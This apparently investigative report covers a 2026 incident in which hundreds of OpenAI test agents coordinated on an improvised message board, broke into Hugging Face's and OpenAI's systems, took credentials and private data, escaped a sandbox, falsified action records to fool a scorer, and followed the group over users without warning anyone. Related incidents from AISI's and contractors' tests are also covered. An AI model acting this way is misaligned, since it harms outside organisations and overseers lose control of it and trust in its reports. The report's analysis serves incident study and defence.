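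That agent's idea was to leave behind a small program that would report to the board when the scorer ran. An agent working alone would have had no use for this, because OpenAI's system shut each agent down after it submitted, before any report could arrive. The early attempts on July 9 showed only that something had read the flag. On July 11 a recruit, with technical help from about half a dozen other agents, sent back the beginning of the command that started the scorer. Later agents used that fragment to design more precise experiments. The episode is one of the incident's clearest examples of a swarm effect.

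#### Failures of coordination

Much of the agents' collective work failed or was wasted. They built easier versions of many target programs and placed them in the store, but never got the test to load one. They also wanted to know why their machines sometimes restarted, because a restart might load one of the easier versions. One agent volunteered to trigger a restart and never reported back. Within ten minutes, the others had concluded that it was permanently lost and warned everyone not to try it again.

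Agents later predicted, on very little evidence, when the next wave of restarts would come, and were wrong. One of these predictions led other agents to hurry their experiments ahead of a wave that did not arrive. Eventually an agent built a monitoring system that recorded restarts automatically, though it seems to have revealed only a minor detail of how the restarts worked.

The rules for shared resources were unreliable too. One agent proposed a high-stakes action and gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it. Nobody answered in time, and the action went ahead. Another agent found that someone had changed the group's shared files despite its HOLD. At first, agents also set off false alarms in the programs meant to report on the scorer, and had to apologise to the board.

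### The attack on Hugging Face

The search for Hugging Face credentials started on July 9, when PHASEONE10841 noticed a restricted dataset there with records of another model's attempts at CyberGym, a benchmark that shares many tasks with ExploitGym. It asked the board whether anyone could get access. At about 09:40 on July 10, 38148c found working credentials exposed on the internet and posted them. OpenAI counts 14 credentials with permission to change content, while Wijk and colleagues mention two. For the rest of the day, agents tried to open accounts and requested access to private datasets. A few requests succeeded, but in some cases Hugging Face's checks rejected the agents as bots.

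Early on Saturday, July 11, the agent 38148c published a malicious dataset that caused a Hugging Face server to disclose internal files, including credentials. Another agent reproduced the technique and posted it. Agents then abandoned other projects to join the attack, and the share of the board's agents taking part rose from about 20% to over 90%.

The figure of over 90% covers only the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, some of which may have taken part only briefly. About 700 agents attacked in all, so roughly 200 had arrived more recently, and these tended to join the attack very soon after finding the board. The percentage therefore describes agents that were already cooperating with one another, and does not imply that nine in ten of OpenAI's agents would attack a company.

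At about 16:00 on July 11, an agent called JAN183411 ran a command of its own on a Hugging Face server. Until then, the agents could read data from such servers but not control them. JAN183411 became one of several coordinators that divided the attackers into "lanes", each responsible for part of the work. Later that day, an agent created a tool for sending instructions to the compromised servers. By around midnight, agents had complete control of one machine and administrator-level access to a cluster, a group of machines managed together. OpenAI says the agents went from the first command to administrator and machine-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

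At about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at once, including all eleven that Wijk and colleagues identified as the main coordinators of the attack. An outside process probably ended their runs, since the agents had not expected to run out of budget together, but the cause is unknown. The remaining agents continued on a smaller scale. They took private benchmark files, including one of 731 megabytes, and entered parts of Hugging Face's network that outsiders could not normally reach.

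On July 13, agents used a stolen key to access Hugging Face's source code and proposed a change to a private repository, but the change never became part of the product. Hugging Face then cut off their access. Some of the remaining agents noticed that their credentials no longer worked, and at least one assumed the service was overloaded and decided to wait.

### Hugging Face's own record

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, attributed the attack to an autonomous agent system working through "a swarm of short-lived sandboxes". The company did not yet know which model was behind it. Its AI-assisted monitoring had detected the attack by connecting separate warning signs. Hugging Face staff tried to analyse the attackers' commands with commercial models, but switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they could run on their own machines, after the providers'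 safeguards blocked the requests. The analysis took hours instead of the days the company would usually have expected.

A much longer account followed on July 27. According to its summary, quoted by the security technologist Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 attacker actions that took place between 02:28 on July 9 and 14:14 on July 13. It reconstructed them mainly from logs that the agents had left on the hacked application on Modal, and compared them with its own records. A diagram in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives 3,779 actions for July 9, 1,135 for July 10, 7,677 for July 11, 3,892 for July 12 and 1,130 for July 13. About 44% of the actions fell on July 11, when traffic on the message board also peaked. Since the board and the Modal application kept separate logs, the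 matching peaks are good support for the sequence that Wijk and colleagues reconstructed.

The four and a half days include the agents' preparations on Modal. The agents spent "roughly two and a half days" in Hugging Face's own systems, according to the company's timeline, as quoted in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. This fits the interval between the malicious dataset early on July 11 and the last recorded action on July 13.

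Hugging Face's summary always refers to "the agent" in the singular. Many agents worked through the same machine on Modal, so they could easily look like one attacker from outside. The estimate of about 700 agents is based on the message board and transcripts held by OpenAI.

### What the agents took, and what they gained

According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers used to process datasets and gained complete control of at least one production machine. They had administrator-equivalent access to one cluster, although OpenAI describes part of this access as read-only. In another cluster, they started a program with extensive privileges. They also downloaded four private code repositories and obtained credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud services and internal messaging platform.

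The known effect on Hugging Face's customers was much smaller than this access might have allowed. The summary quoted by Schneier lists five customer datasets, apparently related to ExploitGym or CyberGym, and some operational data about search queries. Hugging Face found no evidence that the attackers had altered public models or datasets. *SEC536*, a course page from the security training organisation SANS, reports that the company said no user data was taken, which is too broad if the five datasets count as user data. It also reports that Hugging Face rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure, so the cleanup was extensive even though the company found no changes to public content.

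Besides the application on Modal, the agents also used a customer's account at another storage service, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. They got in with the customer's publicly exposed credentials and kept stolen credentials and attack files there from July 9 to 13. OpenAI has found no evidence of further harm to the service.

The attack did very little to advance the agents' own goal. Some aimed to find details of the scorer in Hugging Face's systems, or even a connection to the target programs, but the agents assigned to look for a connection found none. By the end of July 13, the group had still not found a general way to fool the scorer. Because so many runs ended early, most of the leading agents probably never had a chance to submit an answer by any method.

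### OpenAI's own systems and the disclosure

The agents had also been attacking OpenAI. From July 9 they tried to replace a trusted program in the package store with one of their own. They changed the stored copy, but OpenAI found no sign that any other workload ran it. On July 13 they used a new vulnerability to gain administrator access to the rebuilt store and took the key the store used to approve administrators.

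On July 19, agents broke out of the store's software environment, took control of the machine it ran on and moved into connected systems. In a separate run that day, agents based on a different unreleased model found key material and code that earlier agents had left in the store, and used them to regain administrator access without needing to contact those agents. The later agents also gained control of a cluster and created entry points from the internet that may have exposed part of OpenAI's research systems.

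This activity triggered the alert that led OpenAI to the wider incident. The alert came three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the breach. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether the breach affected its own data. While investigating the alert, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to help revoke them. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them, and OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same attack.

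OpenAI stopped the running ExploitGym tests. In the first hours of July 20, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21, reported shutting down all work involving the internal research model's family by July 23, and found and shut down another version on July 29. It has since begun monitoring agents' reasoning, which it believes would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. That judgment was made in hindsight, and staff had already seen signs of the message board in May and June without stopping the agents.

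JFrog, which makes the package store software, worked with OpenAI to reproduce the flaws and check the fixes. The release notes for an updated version credit OpenAI with eight vulnerabilities (Willison 2026, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*).

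## Why the agents left their scope, and what the investigation could not establish

Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and their instructions limited each agent to one specified vulnerability. OpenAI attributes the incident to impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. The data suggest that all three contributed, as did training that had rewarded similar behaviour. They don't show how much each contributed, because neither OpenAI nor the outside investigators have published a rerun of the tests with one of these causes removed.

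### Impossible tasks and long budgets

Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, despite many attempts. According to OpenAI, these tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

Some of the 198 tasks that no model had solved may still be solvable. The ExploitGym paper estimates that in 30 to 40% of the target programs, the specified vulnerability gives an attacker no way to reach the flag. If the programs have similar numbers of tasks, that would be roughly 270 to 360 tasks, well above 198. Agents may have solved some tasks in this group by another route, since OpenAI's version of the test apparently did not check how they obtained a flag. The estimate could also be too high.

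The agent that started the main board, PHASEONE10841, was assigned a bug that affected only data the program immediately threw away, so the bug could not reveal anything. Wijk and colleagues describe how tasks like this led agents to the board. Agents that could not exploit their targets tried to download other versions of the software or look for instructions online. The package store was one of the few services they could reach, and there they came across signs of other agents. The 93% therefore partly reflects where blocked agents looked for help, as well as how willing they were to cheat.

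OpenAI had trained the internal research model to be persistent, and its agents rarely gave up on a task. The longer OpenAI allowed an agent to reason, the more likely the agent was to take part in the message board. Some agents could reason for far longer than OpenAI's public products allow. OpenAI says that agents often turned to less acceptable methods as they went on, which would explain the pattern. An agent that runs for longer also has more time to come across the board, and OpenAI's comparison does not separate these two effects. If each agent had a constant 1% chance per hour of finding the board, about 10% of agents would find it within ten hours and 38% within two days, even if they became no more willing to break rules.

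### What training had rewarded

OpenAI searched the written reasoning from earlier training runs to find out why these agents did not simply report that they had failed their impossible tasks. Cheating had become more common over the runs that contributed to the internal research model. Agents mostly cheated by finding answers on public websites or in a program's version history. During part of one run, they also increasingly probed the surrounding infrastructure, particularly when an expected tool was missing or broken. Some completed their tasks this way and received a reward, which made further probing more likely. OpenAI tries to repair faulty training tasks, but says it cannot easily catch them all in runs of this size.

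OpenAI also found that, over one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly level, but the rate of more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they should not have shared, rose sharply. OpenAI believes agents picked up the habit while training with its official collaboration tool, where working with other agents helped them. They then looked for ways to collaborate even when they did not have the tool.

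The dates are consistent with this explanation. OpenAI trained the internal research model while agents could use the first message board and reach the internet through the package store. Some of that training may therefore have rewarded agents for using a board in the same kind of store where agents built another in July. PHASEONE10841's reasoning reads as if the idea of leaving messages there was new to it, but training could still have had an effect, because a model can acquire a tendency from training without remembering the episodes that produced it.

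All of this evidence consists of trends. Several kinds of misbehaviour can rise together during training because the model is becoming more capable, without one causing another. To show that collaboration training led to the July message board, researchers would have to train a comparable model without collaboration training and see whether its agents still built a message board.

### The motives the agents wrote down

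Wijk and colleagues used an AI classifier to examine the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour, around 08:00 to 09:00 on July 11. The classifier could assign several motives to each agent and assigned nearly four on average.

| Apparent motive for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, its code or direct access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to tasks, or other agents' records | 89 |
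| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping peers or strengthening the group | 21 |

When required to assign each agent one main motive, the classifier picked the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications closely. They also think the two motives often overlapped, because an agent might seek another agent's records for reasons other than copying a solution.

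OpenAI's report says that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions. Early press coverage, including The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, also described the attack as an attempt to steal answers. Wijk and colleagues conclude that learning about the scorer was more important. Their account fits the agents' situation better, because a stolen answer key would have gained the agents little. Many were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution, and the group could calculate the flags itself.

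Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them. JAN183411, the agent that first ran a command on a Hugging Face server, knew another agent had searched one set of records and found nothing. It hoped other logs might contain something new, and reasoned that its large budget would let it help the other agents.

Only 21 of the 100 agents gave helping others as a reason for joining, but agents on the board usually shared discoveries that did nothing for their own tasks, and they rarely asked for anything specific in return. One agent reasoned that it might be unfair to keep a vulnerability to itself when others had tasks and deadlines too, though it noted that nobody had told the agents to help one another. Agents did prefer work that helped with their own tasks, but Wijk and colleagues noticed none that tried to use the others' work without contributing.

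Some evidence suggests that the agents' written reasoning was candid. Although agents put great effort into falsifying the records of their actions, a search found none that disguised their reasoning to fool the scorer. Some seemed to assume that the scorer would not read their reasoning. But even candid reasoning can be incomplete. If a habit from training influenced an agent's decision without appearing in its reasoning, the classifier could not have counted it.

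### Restraint, refusal and silence

The agents often recognised that they were exceeding their scope. Wijk and colleagues found many statements to that effect in samples of 10 to 30 transcripts. In those samples, they found no agent that concluded hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of its task. One agent noted that its user had authorised access only to the target server. Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

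Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that refused outright. It inferred that another agent was probably behind an account uploading malicious datasets to Hugging Face, and decided to stay away from what it called malicious activity. Other agents may also have refused. Over 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board joined the attack, which leaves up to about 50 that did not. Some of those may have objected, while others may have been busy or stopped running.

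A few agents accepted some limits but continued with the attack. One found a key that could restart or delete Hugging Face machines. It held back because of the ethical risk, but continued to use credentials it had no right to. Agent 38148c, which vetoed the email to a researcher, also published the dataset that opened the way into Hugging Face. The limits these agents accepted were much wider than their assigned scope. Overall, ethical concerns rarely changed what agents did.

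No agent is known to have warned a person. A search of all the roughly 1,300 transcripts found three to six agents that considered reporting what other agents were doing, but none did. They thought reporting wasn't their task, or saw no way to do it and didn't look for one. Some reported problems to the message board instead. One agent saw a private key in some logs and asked the board for urgent containment.

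This bears on the theoretical argument that a larger group contains more potential whistleblowers. If 1,300 agents had acted independently and none had raised an alarm, we could be 95% confident that each agent's chance of raising one was below about one in 430. Copies of a model are not independent, so the real uncertainty is greater. Still, the result looks much more like a shared disposition to keep quiet than the hopeful case in which one agent in a hundred speaks up.

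The agents' silence does not seem to have been part of a plan to deceive people. In at least 20% of the transcripts, the agent showed clear interest in falsifying the record of its actions, but in the cases the investigators saw, the aim was always to fool the automated scorer. Agents also often worked around automated security checks, usually because a check blocked their next step. The clearest attempts to mislead people were bland descriptions that agents attached to malicious files and code changes at Hugging Face. OpenAI likewise found little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers. Both the investigators and OpenAI could have missed subtler deception.

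### Shared cheating, or a group that changed its members

Each agent may have been trying to pass its own task by cheating, with the message board letting them pool their efforts. Alternatively, being in a group may have changed the agents' goals, so that they put the group ahead of their own tasks and limits.

The motives in the table support the first reading, since nearly all the agents were seeking something that might help them pass. Agents had also overreached without a group. In May, for example, one agent used a stranger's Hugging Face token to look for a missing file, apparently without encouragement from any other agent. In July, the main coordinator seemed to lose interest in the attack after it failed to find a connection to the target programs, but its run ended too soon afterwards to be sure.

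Even the agents that gave up their own tasks often believed the scorer would fail them anyway, so they had little to lose. The agent that invented one of the riskier experiments withdrew its own version to protect its score.

However, an agent that cared only about its score would gain nothing by helping others once its own chance had gone. These agents did help, and some called this altruistic. One recruit reasoned, "We should obey collective." Some agents also seem to have followed the board's rules instead of the user's. An agent that had obtained credentials for a cloud service noted that the board had issued no HOLD against using them elsewhere, and took this lack of objection from other agents as permission to find out what the credentials opened. OpenAI's own explanation gives some support to this reading, because it cites messages that caused other models to deviate from their goal.

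The attack could have grown rapidly without a change in the agents' aims, so its growth is weaker evidence of such a change than it first appears. Once one agent had shown that it could extract files from Hugging Face's servers, hundreds of copies with similar problems might each have learned of this from a message and decided that it was now the most promising project.

Collaboration training may also have disposed the agents to help one another before they found the board, by teaching the model to treat other agents as teammates and their requests as legitimate assignments. Finding the board would then only have triggered that disposition. An OpenAI researcher suggested to Wijk and colleagues that this training could explain why agents accepted assignments from others, but the question was outside the investigators' remit. The explanation would account for how quickly agents cooperated,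 even with agents that had different tasks.

The evidence best supports a combination of the two readings. Wanting to pass gave agents a reason to look for forbidden routes, and the group gave them a target, working tools and, in some cases, a sense of permission. The experiments in which agents risked their own tasks are good evidence that at least some pursued an aim beyond their own score. It is still unclear whether that aim came from the group or from their earlier training.

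### OpenAI's outlier argument

OpenAI describes the incident as misaligned behaviour in an "outlier scenario", and stresses that the tests lacked the protections of its public products. OpenAI had switched off its filters for dangerous requests and left out the standing instructions that tell agents in its products to stay within bounds. The tests also didn't use auto-review, a system in which a second model checks risky actions before they happen. OpenAI says the filters would have flagged the agents' output on the test tasks. In preliminary experiments with runs from the incident, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

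OpenAI's strongest evidence is its finding that production settings can reduce how often a model compromises infrastructure by a factor of more than 100, compared with the simpler instructions used in research. The report attributes the reduction to ChatGPT's harness and instructions in one passage, and to those of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, in another.

OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and says only that the rate "can" drop this far, so the figure may be the best result rather than the average. The report gives the ratio without the underlying rates. OpenAI had withdrawn the internal research model from its researchers after the incident, so it may have run the test on a different model. Wijk and colleagues did not examine the result, and no outside body is known to have confirmed it.

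Even a real hundredfold drop may not be enough to prevent compromises by very large groups. Suppose the chance that an agent compromises outside infrastructure falls from one in 100 to one in 10,000. Among 20,000 independent agents, the expected number that do so falls from 200 to two, but the chance that at least one does is still about 86%. If an agent that succeeds can share its method, the others may not need to find it. Production settings also offer no protection in research, where developers run unreleased models and sometimes remove safeguards on purpose.

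The attack on Hugging Face was unusual in its scale and severity, but the conditions behind it were less so. Although their exact combination may have been rare, "outlier" is a poor description of the behaviour that made the attack possible. More than a fifth of the test's tasks had never been solved by any model, OpenAI had deliberately trained for persistence, and agents that had built a message board in May built another within about a day of the tests restarting in July. The Decoder notes that METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published that May, had documented 44 incidents at several companies in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

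Wijk and colleagues cannot settle this disagreement. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of whether the incident was part of a broader pattern.

### What the investigators could not examine

In July, before the investigation began, METR proposed how independent researchers should examine serious incidents of this kind. The Decoder lists the access METR wanted, and the investigators received only part of it.

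| Access METR had proposed | Access in this investigation |
|---|---|
| Running all the models involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, which the investigators used for analysis; not the internal research model |
| Complete transcripts or environments | About 1,300 transcripts and the main message board, almost entirely from July 7 to 13 |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers in some depth |
| Searches of training data for similar behaviour | Outside the agreed scope |
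| Experiments that remove parts of the training data | Outside the agreed scope |

The investigators could not run the internal research model, and this is the most serious gap in explaining the agents' behaviour. The transcripts alone cannot establish why the agents left their scope or how often the model behaves this way. With access to the model, the investigators could have given its agents solvable tasks, shorter budgets or no messages from other agents, and seen which change made them stay within scope. They could also have measured how often its agents leave their scope.

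Wijk and colleagues had a nearly complete set of transcripts by the end. On their first two visits to OpenAI, they had about 285, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the attack. These covered only around 30% of the relevant agent activity. For the third visit, OpenAI simply searched for agents that had used the main board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them from the first set. The investigators traced 100 random messages and found the probable source of 99. With this wider access, they also discovered that agents had successfully falsified some of their records, which they had missed on the first two visits.

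OpenAI defined the period under investigation and could remove any non-public information from the published report. The seven agreed questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they say so, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions. They stand by those conclusions, but acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of their drafting decisions.

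An essay in the national-security magazine War on the Rocks objects that outside scrutiny began only after OpenAI had detected and framed the incident, and that OpenAI then chose the period to be examined and provided much of the data. It calls the disclosure valuable but no substitute for external governance. The criticism is strongest on the causes, because the investigation's agreed scope excluded much of the evidence needed to establish them. It is weaker on the sequence of events, since Hugging Face had its own records of the attack.

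The two August reports are not fully independent either. OpenAI used the outside investigation by Wijk and colleagues in preparing its own account, but they neither saw that account before publication nor checked its claims. The reports also appear to conflict on one point. OpenAI says it observed attempts to falsify records of actions, but that none affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see. Wijk and colleagues found falsified outputs in dozens of the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. The two statements may refer to different logs, but if they refer to the same ones, OpenAI's claim is wrong.

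#### AI agents as investigators

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so Wijk and colleagues delegated most of the analysis to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages, and the investigators could check only part of this output. One agent overlooked a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

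The analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. One described a change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the change was malicious and deceptive. A second agent, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the board had approved the change. Wijk and colleagues worry that such biases made the studied agents' motives look better and their coordination look more impressive than they were. They saw no clear case of an analysis agent lying, but could not rule it out. The counts of motives are therefore rough estimates, and the failure to find evidence of deception is less conclusive than it would be after a thorough human review.

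#### No isolated agents for comparison

The investigators had no comparable group of isolated agents to measure the swarm effect against. OpenAI selected nearly all the transcripts because the agents in them had used the message board. Many of the tens of thousands of agents it launched never used the board, but they would make a poor comparison because agents with solvable tasks and short budgets were less likely to reach it.

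Wijk and colleagues think a lone agent could not have reached some of the group's milestones, but they find the net benefit of coordination hard to determine. The effect of coordination may depend on which outcome is measured. Communication very probably increased the harm to Hugging Face, since agent 38148c apparently began looking for credentials at another agent's request, and hundreds of agents then built on what it found.

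Coordination may even have hindered the agents' own goal of passing the test. They could already calculate the flags, but instead of submitting them, they warned one another about a check that OpenAI had not included. Isolated agents might have made the same mistake, because the idea of such a check came from the published ExploitGym paper.

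## Other incidents and ordinary use of agent groups

AI companies and a government institute recorded several other incidents in 2025 and 2026 in which agents broke into systems or deceived people. In most of them, an agent acted alone or people used agents as tools. In one incident, during a test in Britain, separate agents found one another and cooperated without anyone asking them to.

| Case | Did agents coordinate? | Was it unasked? | Did it affect outside systems? | Who checked it? |
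|---|---|---|---|---|
| British government test, July 2026 | Yes, but one agent took most of the actions | Yes | Yes, mainly on GitHub | The institute that ran the test; GitHub confirmed some violations |
| Anthropic's models in a contractor's tests, disclosed July 2026 | None reported | Yes, the assigned targets were fictional | Three organisations | Anthropic |
| Google's model in a contractor's test, May 2026 | None reported | Yes, the assigned target was fictional | Three companies | Google; the contractor confirmed the fault in the test |
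| OpenAI's model in a contractor's test, disclosed in 2026 | None reported | Yes, the assigned target was simulated | One website | OpenAI |
| Meta's model in a contractor's test, disclosed in 2026 | None reported | Apparently | Extent unclear | Meta |
| Espionage campaign, September 2025 | Not established | No, people directed it | About 30 organisations targeted | Anthropic |
| Attacks using the ARTEX platform, since August 2026 | Possible | No, people directed them | Organisations in many industries | FBI |

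### Agents that found one another in a British test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across seven models in July 2026. The agents worked on a simulated network, and AISI gave them internet access so they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 actions that agents took against real people and organisations between July 25 and 28, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in a combined 44 runs.

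In the most serious case, one Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created false identities to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. When another user called the code malicious, the agent denied wrongdoing and replaced the code with a new version, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The maintainer refused the change.

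This agent acted alone but posed as a group. Herald Business' *AI agents met on the real internet* quotes its reasoning that endorsements posted a few minutes apart would look like independent opinions. In July, by contrast, Hugging Face had mistaken hundreds of agents for one attacker. The number of accounts or machines in an attack is therefore a poor guide to the number of agents behind it.

Agents cooperated in a separate run of the test. One Mythos 5 agent published the credentials for its GitHub account so that other agents on the same challenge could find them, and others began using the account. GitHub limited the account to 5,000 requests an hour, so one agent posted a guide asking the others to use them sparingly. The guide also told them to add to shared files without overwriting them, and to leave ten minutes between changes. OpenAI's agents had developed similar rules for shared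 resources on their message board.

Wijk and colleagues say that improvised message boards have appeared in incidents involving other companies' agents, citing AISI's report. The report supports this for only one other company's model, in one evaluation. AISI found public messages offering collaboration, along with accounts and files that later agents found and reused. The report describes nothing like the hundreds of agents that divided up the work on Hugging Face, and AISI traced most of the 19 actions to a single agent.

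The case is still relevant to explaining what happened in July, because agents running on a different developer's model, in a different organisation's test, also began to communicate through shared infrastructure. OpenAI's training alone cannot explain this behaviour. However, Anthropic also builds systems in which agents work together, and its training may have encouraged a similar habit.

In the same test, agents also behaved alike without cooperating. iTnews reports that agents in four separate Mythos 5 runs independently used the same kind of public service to connect their attack tools to the internet. The GPT-5.6 Sol agent did the same. Someone who saw only the traffic might have inferred that the agents shared a plan.

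#### Causes and beliefs

AISI's explanation resembles OpenAI's. The challenge was hard, the agents were persistent, and faulty instructions in some runs led an agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules. But AISI found that this did not fully explain the behaviour, because agents also overreached in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly. AISI had not explicitly forbidden them to deceive people or misuse the internet connection. It says such instructions had not previously seemed necessary for models with alignment training.

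AISI had also switched off the providers' filters for dangerous requests, so the share of runs in which agents overreached doesn't apply to the public products. But no agent needed to break out of a sandbox, and AISI saw none try.

It is unclear how far the agents knew they were exceeding their scope. Mythos 5 first considered that the whole internet might be a simulation. It later concluded that GitHub was probably real and that its actions had real consequences, but it still seems to have treated the two developers it had chosen as part of the exercise. They had no connection to the test, and it had chosen them because of coincidental matches in names and web addresses. AISI says its analysis gives a mixed picture of what the agent believed and when.

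AISI reports that it found no resulting real-world harm, though some actions had limited effects in contained circumstances. Herald Business reports that malware from the agents ran in at least 53 GitHub repositories. Both can be true if the malware did no damage there, but AISI's finding does not rule out undiscovered harm. AISI planned an outside review by METR. Until METR or another body completes one, the detailed account of the agents' behaviour rests mainly on AISI's own analysis.

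### One contractor's faulty tests

Another set of breaches began in tests run by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for their developers. Irregular gave agents fictional targets in environments that were supposed to have no internet connection. A configuration fault let the agents reach the internet, and agents from several companies attacked real systems.

Anthropic discovered that three of its models, Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research prototype, had entered the systems of three organisations. Paganini (2026) reports in *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* that each model behaved differently once there was evidence that the targets were real. Anthropic had turned off the filters and monitoring it uses for its public models, but all three models had received their safety training.

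Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test in May 2026. It guessed a password in one case and used login details from public records in the other two. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports Google's explanation that the model mistook the websites for part of the test and stopped each time before doing further damage. OpenAI offered a similar explanation after GPT-5.6 Sol exploited a basic flaw in a real website. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests* reports that the agents in that test had been told they had no internet access. Meta said its own case involved neither an escape from a secure environment nor an advanced attack.

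None of these accounts describes agents communicating with one another, so they appear to involve single agents. They also provide less independent evidence than incidents with separate causes would. Irregular said that Google's case had the same cause as the others. A single fault had put models from four developers in the same misleading situation, in which they were told to attack and had good reason to think that anything they could reach was a legitimate target.

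An agent's response to signs that a target is real reveals more about its propensities. ETV Bharat contrasts Gemini, which stopped, with Claude, which continued after realising it was accessing real companies. Paganini reports that the three Claude models behaved differently, in which case that contrast is too simple. Anthropic has since disclosed a fourth hacking incident.

### METR's 44 incidents

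METR's *Frontier Risk Report* covers a wider range of misbehaviour. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and extensive non-public information for it. METR documented 44 incidents of deliberate misbehaviour. According to The Decoder, these include agents escaping sandboxes, giving themselves additional permissions, inventing results and trying to cover their tracks.

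The total includes both invented results and sandbox escapes, so it is not a count of break-ins. Its categories don't separate agents working alone from agents working together, so it provides no evidence of a swarm effect.

Nobody can calculate a rate from METR's count, either, without knowing how many runs the companies searched and how carefully. A company that monitors its agents closely will find more incidents than one that doesn't, even if their agents behave identically. METR has since asked companies to log such incidents systematically. It published its count in May, before the companies and AISI disclosed the test breaches described above.

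### Attacks that people directed

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group linked to the Chinese government had used Claude in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations, including government bodies and financial institutions. Claude Code carried out an estimated 80 to 90% of the actions automatically, according to Exame's *IAs podem derrubar a internet?* (2025). The attackers got the model to comply partly by having it play a cybersecurity employee. Claude's mistakes included inventing information and going to unnecessary lengths to obtain data that was already public.

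The security researcher Michał Woźniak called the campaign sophisticated automation rather than intelligence and accused Anthropic of exaggerating the danger. Even by Anthropic's account, people set the aim and manipulated the model into pursuing it. The campaign is therefore evidence of capability, but the high share of automated actions does not show that agents would have started such a campaign themselves.

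More attackers have since acquired similar tools. On November 13, 2026, the FBI warned that criminals and state-aligned hackers were using ARTEX, an open-source platform that uses a language model to automate intrusions. According to the warning, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026), attackers had used ARTEX since at least August against targets in industries such as finance, energy and healthcare. Three days later, Google warned that attackers were using autonomous systems to study software updates, identify the flaws they fixed and build attacks that exploit those flaws.

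Fetterman (2026), in *The Great Escape*, compares such attacks with the behaviour of OpenAI's agents. He works for Talos, the security research group of the technology company Cisco. He expects three habits of OpenAI's agents to appear in deliberate attacks as well:

- storing results so that they remain available after an agent stops;
- acting in bursts, with pauses while the model reasons;
- labelling their own work in ways that reveal how they have divided it.

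Defenders could look for these signs, although deliberate attackers leave fewer of them. OpenAI's agents had to improvise with public internet services, so outsiders could see their activity. Attackers who build their own infrastructure can keep much of this activity private.

Fetterman says the activity of OpenAI's swarm is fully traceable through public records. This can be true only of what the agents did through public services, because the main message board in July was inside OpenAI's package store. He also says the activity began in June, but OpenAI says agents reached the internet through the store in May. His comparison is more useful as a guide to what defenders might see than as a complete history of the swarm.

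Cost may limit how often attackers use large groups of agents. Fetterman quotes an example from Noam Brown of OpenAI in which four agents finish a task in half the time one would need. This uses twice as much computation, so an attacker would pay double for the speed. A group makes sense when speed matters or when the work divides easily, as when attackers probe many targets at once.

The attacks with ARTEX show that agent-driven intrusion was happening outside laboratories by the autumn of 2026. People chose to launch these attacks, so they are not a second case like July's. Fetterman notes that such attack platforms can support several agents working together, but a group that people build for an attack is acting within the scope they gave it.

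### Large groups with no reported breach

A list of incidents leaves out the agent groups that worked without incident. OpenAI used on the order of 10,000 agents at once to produce its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. Fetterman says the run lasted 88 hours. If all 10,000 agents had worked throughout, the total would be 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of continuous work by one agent. There is no reported breach from this run.

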